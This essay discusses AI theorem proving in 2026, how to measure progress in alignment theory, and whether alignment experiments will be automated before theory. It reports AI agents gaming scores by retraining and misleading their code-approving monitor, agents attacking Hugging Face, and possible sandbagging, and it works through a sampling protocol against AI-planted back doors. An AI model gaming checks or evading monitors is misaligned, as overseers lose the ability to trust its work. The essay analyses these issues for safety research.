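On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medalists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that famous problems had long served as landmarks because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks, and often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The medalists called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned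 that mass-producing answers could work against understanding.

Howlett (2026) points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. In *Math 2.0*, an October lecture at Caltech, Tao (2026) argued that proofs used to be scarce, and mathematicians built their institutions and incentives around that scarcity. He said AI companies then concentrated on mathematics because people can check proofs objectively, proofs need no laboratory, and there is plenty of good training data. Now that proofs are abundant, Tao argued, the number of solved problems no longer tracks what mathematicians want in the long run, and blindly optimizing for it does harm.

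### Theorems as a currency

Mathematicians' careers depend on how many theorems they can prove and what kinds, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). Bessis calls this system the theorem economy. Under its unwritten rules, he says, definitions earn no points, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

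Bessis's favorite theorem shows how this can go wrong. He found it after leaving academia to start a company, just before his last invited conference talk, and only had time to add it as a remark on the final slide. He hoped that a young mathematician would write it up as part of a larger theory. He now thinks that hope was foolish, because claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone else to do the work.

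Bessis thinks the number of proved theorems was once a useful measure of progress. Theorems were so hard to prove that people could reach them only by slowly building concepts and getting used to them, so a hard theorem was good evidence that somebody understood something new. If an AI proves a theorem without teaching anyone the concepts, the proof is no longer good evidence of that. Thurston had warned against counting theorems long before. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes as his motto Thurston's remark that mathematicians aren't trying to meet an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

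The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October show that a total can be a poor measure of progress. The total depends on whether one counts the manuscripts, the smaller number of families they belong to, or only the 300 main results that Lean had checked. The Indian Express reported that two of the three withdrawn manuscripts depended on the third, so a single sign error reduced the number of manuscripts by three.

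According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote in a guest post on Tao's blog that the collection contained some outstanding ideas. But he thought that the papers were badly written and broke the profession's rules for citing earlier work, and that some were wrong. He also thinks that fears for whole branches of mathematics are exaggerated. He argues that solving a field's central problems marks the edge of what people know and doesn't finish the field, just as the periodic table didn't finish chemistry. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objected to expecting researchers to check a "deluge of unverified proofs" unpaid.

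### What solved problems are good for

More than 7,200 people had signed the medalists' declaration by 16 September, but it also had critics. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies by Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, and Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but he points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for publishing as much as possible, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at it.

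Nguyen argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry, is so long that no individual can absorb all of it. He adds that if a famous problem turns out to be easy for a machine, that is itself a discovery.

This defense is probably stronger for alignment theory than for pure mathematics. Someone who installs a verified firewall doesn't need to understand the proof that it works, and may not mind if nobody does. But they do need to understand what the theorem claims and assumes, and that gets harder as the number of theorems grows.

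Solved problems also gave the public unusually good evidence about what AI can do. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, put current models at about the level of contest problems. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, notes that this estimate was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. That result would have been very hard to fake, because the problem was old and well known and mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof. Scores on a company's own tests are much less convincing to outsiders, who can't easily tell whether the test was hard or whether the answers had leaked into the training data.

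Such evidence can affect what people do about AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*) that he was confident AI would very shortly become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and that he wanted to steer people into safety work.

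When a prover solves a famous problem, other people chose that problem, usually long before, because they cared about the answer. A prover that picks its own statements can pick easy ones. So the number of problems solved from somebody else's list is a much better measure of progress than the number of theorems proved. Alignment theory has few such problems. The conjecture about natural latents was one, and its proof was good evidence of progress partly because Wentworth and Lorell had offered money for it more than a year earlier.

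Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that companies are mining fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Tao wrote that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now attract a huge AI effort to solve it, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. The young mathematician Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, several AI companies had announced numerically stronger results. Each result adds one to a count of theorems, whether or not it contains a new idea.

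### Why cheap proofs weaken the count

Suppose a researcher can think of 1,000 statements to prove, 20 of which are worth proving, and each proof takes two months. She can prove only six a year, so she has a strong reason to choose them from the 20. If her judgement is good, nearly all six will be worthwhile.

Now suppose a machine proves all 1,000 in a week. The count is more than 160 times higher, while the number of worthwhile results has risen from 6 to 20. The researcher now has every result she wanted, which is a real improvement. But the total doesn't show that 980 of the theorems are worthless, and somebody still has to find the other 20. In Live Science, Yates makes a similar point about papers, citations and prizes, measures that people designed when sophisticated mathematics took a great deal of human time.

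The example also assumes the researcher isn't trying to raise the count. If her funding depends on the count, she may stop looking for the 20 good statements and write thousands of easy ones instead.

Slow proofs had useful side effects too. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao compares AI to cars, which got people to their destinations faster but clogged streets built for pedestrians and carriages. People who worked slowly towards a proof became experts, explored the surrounding area, found new questions and recorded which approaches had failed, but someone who receives a finished proof from a machine gets none of these benefits.

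Alignment theorists would lose a lot if failed attempts went unrecorded, since much of what they have learned about corrigibility consists of attempted definitions and the reasons they don't work. They could ask an AI to keep a record of its failed attempts, but no one would have an incentive to read it if only theorems counted as progress.

### One theorem in two versions

Consider an AI that writes software for a company. Some of the files may contain sabotage, such as a hidden way for the AI to get into the system later, and human reviewers check for it. Here is a theorem about this process:

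*If the reviewers catch every sabotaged file, the company releases no sabotaged files.*

It is true, and a Lean proof would take a line or two. It is also useless, because anyone who could establish the assumption would already know the conclusion. Here is another version:

*If at least 5% of the files are sabotaged and reviewers always recognize sabotage when they look at it, checking 59 files at random will find some with a probability of more than 95%, however many files there are.*

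The proof is also short. Each check misses with probability at most 0.95, and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485. But a company can use this theorem to decide how many files to check and to work out when random checks won't help. If the AI needs to sabotage only one file in a thousand, the company has to check about 3,000 files to be equally confident, so it would need a different defense against a single hidden back door.

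Lean would mark each theorem as proved, and each would add one to the count. Someone who wanted a higher count could raise it in several ways.

One way to prove a theorem without making progress is to choose a convenient definition. Suppose a company defines a "sabotaged" file as one that fails the automatic tests, and releases only files that pass them. It can then prove that it releases no sabotaged files, even if one of them contains a back door that the tests miss. Li's published safety constraint has the same fault, because every possible AI satisfies it.

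A theorem's conclusion can also follow trivially from its assumptions, as in the theorem about perfect reviewers. The extreme case is a vacuous theorem, whose assumptions contradict each other. Strong assumptions aren't always a sign of padding, though. The theorem about 59 checks also assumes that reviewers recognize sabotage when they see it, but the company can test this by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find only half, the same calculation gives 119 checks instead of 59.

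Splitting one result into many is even easier. An author could replace a general formula with 500 separate theorems, one for each combination of a whole-number sabotage rate from 1% to 50% and a whole-number confidence level from 90% to 99%. Yates gives an elementary example in which an AI could prove that the square of any number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of any number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on forever.

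Finally, an author can describe standard mathematics in safety vocabulary. If we replace "sabotaged files" with "defective light bulbs", the theorem about 59 checks becomes a textbook quality-control result. Calling it an alignment theorem adds nothing to mathematics. The theorem is still the more useful of the two, so a funder that rewarded only new mathematics would also misjudge it.

All of this can happen without anyone being dishonest. If developers rewarded a model for every accepted theorem with the word "safe" in it, training would favor whichever of these methods produced such theorems most easily.

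### Better measures

A result that rules out a proposal people held is a good sign of progress. The proof that utility indifference lets an agent leave the shutdown button out of its successor did this, and so did the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. It is hard to get credit this way for a trivial theorem, since people rarely hold proposals that a trivial theorem refutes. But an AI can invent a weak proposal and immediately refute it, and researchers could defend bad ideas so that their colleagues can refute them. To prevent this, a funder could count only proposals that people had defended in print before the work began, and ask those people whether they had changed their minds. Some won't admit that they have, or will say that the theorem refutes only one formal version of their idea.

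Another measure is whether a result changes the design of a system or a decision to deploy it. If a company planned to check 20 files and checks 59 after seeing the theorem, the theorem has mattered. This measure is probably the closest to what people want from alignment research. But a company can also cite a theorem to support something it had already decided to do, so it should write down its plan before it sees the result.

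A decision can also change for the worse. A theorem based on a bad definition might persuade a company to release a dangerous system, and the theorem would then score very well. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that Tao has a related worry about power grids, air traffic control and drug development. He fears people will hand such problems to AI without understanding the mathematical models, and so won't notice when a solution works only in the model. Anyone who measures progress by decisions therefore has to judge whether the decisions were good, which may take years.

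Theorists could also be asked to predict the results of experiments. A theorem about which training methods make agents avoid shutdown would become much more credible if someone trained the agents and they behaved as it implied. Authors can game this by predicting what everybody already expects, or by making many predictions and reporting only the successes. If each of 20 independent predictions has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Authors should therefore register all their predictions in advance, alongside the guesses of people who haven't seen the theory.

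Failed predictions shouldn't count too heavily against a theory that is still being built. In *Terence Tao*, an interview about scientific discovery, Dwarkesh Patel notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth in the center. Astronomers who judged theories only by their current accuracy would have kept Ptolemy's. A good early theory of agency might likewise predict the behavior of today's models worse than a rule of thumb does.

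Measuring progress by reuse gives credit for definitions. Bessis never submitted the preprint with his favorite definitions to a journal, but other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times, and a 700-page book adopted some of its language. Lean makes reuse easy to measure, because a program can list every definition and lemma that a proof depends on. Reuse is also easy to fake, since an AI can route thousands of proofs through a lemma they don't need. It is better evidence of progress when it comes from people who are outside the original group and had other definitions to choose from, though even they may all be building on the same mistake.

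Tao proposed a different kind of measure at a Stanford symposium in the spring. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that what matters is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". Calegari similarly wants departments to rely less on publication lists when hiring and more on conversations about mathematics and where it should go. Audience questions are a good way to expose the theorem about perfect reviewers, because somebody will ask how the reviewers catch everything. But a confident speaker may still get away with a poor answer, and an AI can coach people for the likely questions.

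The main problem with talks is time, since one-hour talks on all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts would take 18 working weeks. A funder could instead choose theorems at random and ask independent experts to explain what each one is good for. If all 59 theorems in a sample are worthwhile, the funder can be about 95% confident that less than 5% of the collection is padding. The funder has to draw the sample itself, because authors who choose which theorems to present will choose their best.

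## Will alignment theory be automated before alignment experiments?

Around the turn of 2025, many people in AI safety thought theory was useful mainly if powerful AI was still a long way off. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written by an undergraduate, argued instead that AI would help theory sooner than any other kind of alignment research. It estimated that theorists had two to three months to prepare for near-superhuman Lean provers.

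### Why theory might come first

The student's main reason was that Lean provides a very clean training signal, because its kernel can check every proof. The kernel also rejects flawed proofs, however capable the AI that wrote them, and theorists can find out whether a lemma is true without training a model.

The student hoped for a period in which AI could solve problems like a brilliant PhD student but was still fairly bad at long-term planning. During that period, the main limit on theory would be how quickly people could think of good questions.

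AI systems became extremely good at Lean, but later than the student expected. DeepMind reported its solutions to nine Erdős problems in May 2026, more than a year after the student's two-to-three-month forecast had run out, and the Riemann proof came six months later. One reader had replied, too cautiously, that the wait could easily last several years, because there was little evidence that OpenAI's latest models had improved at anything beyond mathematics and coding.

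If there was a period when AI systems were good at proving theorems but poor at planning, it was short. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours.

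The prediction about alignment has been the least accurate. Nearly two years later, the theorem about natural latents is still the clearest case of an AI prover settling an open alignment question. Meanwhile, AI agents have started to run alignment experiments from start to finish.

### Why experiments might come first

Carlsmith expects more from experiments than from formal methods. Researchers can read every number inside an AI model, change any of them, and run the same test thousands of times, which biologists can't do with a brain. He suggests automating experimental work first, then using it to find out how far people can trust AI with research that is harder to check.

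Carlsmith thinks most of the work needed to automate conceptual research may be experimental. For example, researchers could put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and count how many an AI-assisted reviewer finds. They could train a model on easy physics problems and test whether it stays reliable on harder ones before using it on questions whose answers nobody can check. They could also ask an AI to forecast the future of a simulated civilization, then run the simulation to check the forecast.

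A prover can't replace these tests, because no theorem can establish how many mistakes a particular reviewer will miss. But the tests can mislead if the AI deliberately distorts the evidence. A model that does honest work only on problems people can mark would pass the physics test and then fail on the problems they can't. Mistakes planted for a test may also be easier to spot than the ones an AI makes by itself, which Bowkis and colleagues warned may be unlike human mistakes.

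### Ten failures and a leaderboard

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that alignment experiments can be automated. The researchers chose ten ways in which language models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce each one.

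Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, experimenting on small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. An agent read earlier papers and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one AI chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result on a leaderboard.

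The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method closes. If a model starts at 60% on a benchmark and training raises it to 70%, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. The program combines the results from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve all of them. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 64% of one gap and 4% of the other scores √(0.64 × 0.04) = 16%, although the ordinary average is 34%.

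The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on ten further benchmarks the agents had not seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In tests on sycophancy, however, the full system closed only between 23% and 29% of the gap. The models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues reject methods that damage a model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

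They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The best of many attempts can look good by luck alone. If 150 useless methods were scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the best would seem to help by about 8 points.

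The agents did 30 runs starting from a human idea and 30 without one, and the idea made no clear difference. This suggests that current agents don't need much guidance once people have chosen the benchmarks. But 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same technique from a 2023 paper, so the result doesn't show that the agents are inventive.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A few agents tried to mislead the AI monitor that approved their code. None of the 39 attempts became the reported method for any failure, but the monitors were also Claude models and might have missed more determined cheating.

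In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had already had some alignment training. After training on Sonnet's data, it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

### The same model without a score

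Chen and colleagues' agents had a numerical score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 on research questions that had no such score.

They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how language models represent different personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for data tables is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

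The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "a huge leap".

The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one technical fault. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled the original authors' own first ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.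 Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same problems that the human authors later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. This might mean AI is already better at judging research than doing it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

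Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these failures may not last.

Both studies used the same model, so its general ability can't explain the contrast between them. The most obvious of the many differences between the tasks is that Chen and colleagues' agents could see after each attempt whether they were doing better. An AI prover working on a fixed Lean statement is in much the same position, while an AI that has to define corrigibility is closer to the agents in the other study, whose papers its authors rejected.

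### How much research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 a model "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work at AL5.

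The increase is striking, but it isn't evidence that Claude has become good at choosing research questions, because an agent that does all the engineering for a paper has completed most of the task even if the paper is bad. The index also covers AI development in general rather than alignment, and there is no equivalent figure for theory.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges difficulties, including that companies have no standard way to measure AI's role in R&D and that AI systems may end up judging AI-generated work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures are better evidence of how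 much work Anthropic hands to Claude than of how much faster that makes its research.

### From the question to the result

People still choose most of the questions in both kinds of research. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, and Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. People may also have to choose an approach. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the two to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

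Experimenters can find questions more easily than theorists can, which puts experiments slightly ahead. A user who catches a chatbot lying, for example, has found something to study before anyone has defined deception. This advantage disappears for failures that are too rare in current models for anyone to have noticed, and Chen and colleagues list such failures as a serious problem for their approach.

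Someone then has to turn the question into something a machine can score. For each of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, a person first read about 25 examples and 25 model answers. A theorist instead has to write definitions and a formal statement. Experiments are ahead here too, because a hidden benchmark can reveal that the training benchmark was a bad choice. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to the hidden one. Theorists could do something similar by setting aside some cases on which everybody agrees and checking each new definition against them. Experiments are only ahead if people build the benchmarks, though. When agents had to design the whole test themselves, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, they did it badly.

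Theory clearly has the advantage over experiments once there is a fixed statement to prove. If a prover makes 150 attempts and a sound kernel accepts one of them, the theorem is proved, even if the other 149 failed. Resubmitting a bad proof won't get it accepted, but training the same model again can produce a higher score by chance.

The difference in cost between proofs and experiments can be small. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, not counting the AI chips. DeepMind spent a few hundred dollars on each Erdős problem it solved, not counting its failures. But Chen and colleagues ran cheap experiments on small models. They expect that some dangerous behavior will appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to observe it reliably. That would make experiments much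 more expensive relative to proofs.

AI is not good at the last stage of either kind of research, working out what a result means. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, and he considers such explanation the purpose of mathematics.

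An alignment theorem can be useful even if nobody understands its proof, but finding out whether its assumptions hold for a trained network usually takes an experiment. Experimenters have the same kind of problem, since a better benchmark score may not mean better behavior, but they can investigate it with another test. Chen and colleagues, for example, had an AI auditor invent new situations and talk to the trained models for up to five turns. So people can't fully automate theory about real systems until they have automated the experiments that test its assumptions.

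### Was the Riemann proof good news?

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026), published three days after Alpöge released his proof, defends something close to the student's hope. Snider argues that AI became superhuman at research before it became broadly able to act on its own in the world, and that this order is lucky because people can use the research ability to make later systems safe. He calls the order a coincidence, since AI companies were trying to build both abilities.

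Snider was replying to people who thought the proof was a bad sign for AI safety, and he gives a post by the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was also alarmed, and the blogger thezvi quotes his reasons in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky wrote that people had for decades named the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same production line might soon make uranium that is.

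Snider agrees that AI is likely to advance very quickly, but doesn't think the proof makes a catastrophe more likely. Some researchers had feared a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behavior doesn't. Snider says this didn't happen. Claude worked on the problem for weeks and didn't break into a university's computers to find someone else's solution. It also didn't pretend the problem was too hard, and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if it had. The outcome was also better than in an example Understanding AI cites from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into a giant computer to do it.

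This is some evidence that Claude is well behaved, but it is weaker than Snider suggests. Alpöge was guiding the work, and Lean would have rejected a false proof, so Claude had little to gain from faking one. Chen and colleagues' agents were also Claude models, and some cheated when doing so could raise a noisy score. Snider hopes that an AI that got through 175,000 Lean files can also work through the billions of features inside a neural network. But Lean checked every one of those files, and there is no similar check for most claims about what a feature does.

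The order of events is also less clear-cut than Snider says. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, four months before the proof. One commenter asked how research differs from "broad real-world autonomy", apart from needing no robots. Snider could reply that the July agents were much less capable than people at most practical tasks, but they were capable enough to do real damage.

Another commenter thinks the news is good only if there is a working alignment method for an automated researcher to find. The commenter admits to having no real argument but suspects that no method will keep working once a superintelligence wants it to fail. If so, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would be excellent at helping to build more powerful AI but wouldn't help control it. The commenter wants companies to slow down and put far more effort into alignment. This would also make sense on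 Snider's view, because it would give people more time to use the automated researcher they already have.

Yudkowsky's argument partly supports Snider. If AI is becoming very good at anything people can test, it should become very good at the testable parts of alignment, including proofs and experiments like Chen and colleagues'. The disagreement is then mostly about how much of alignment people can test before building a system too dangerous to experiment on.

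### Do capabilities benefit as much?

Proofs are probably more useful for alignment research than for making AI more capable. A capabilities researcher can test a new network design by training a small version and seeing whether it performs better, without needing to know why. An alignment researcher may want to know what a system will do in a situation too dangerous to create, and a theorem can sometimes cover such a situation.

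Provers can still help capabilities research directly. One problem in the DeepMind study was to find settings that make an optimization algorithm converge faster, and developers use algorithms of this general kind to train networks. The indirect effects may be larger, because developers who learn how to train a model on proofs can use similar methods on other tasks with a reliable score, and capabilities research has many such tasks. Understanding AI also raises the opposite possibility, that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Even this narrower skill could speed up AI research, because coding is a large part of it.

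Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up capabilities research. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone, and the summary doesn't single out theorem proving.

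Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally wouldn't be enough if alignment is behind. Suppose that, at the current pace, alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous systems are five years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous systems arrive in two and a half years, but the alignment work takes five. If AI triples the speed of alignment research alone, the work takes three years and four months and finishes before dangerous systems arrive.

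Companies can also change the balance by deciding what their AI works on. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety, and about 12% of the part that AI directed, Mint reports. The company considers these estimates conservative and, according to Business Today, notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. This is especially true of theory. A company could run provers on far more alignment questions than anyone has written down, and doing so would barely raise the 6% figure.
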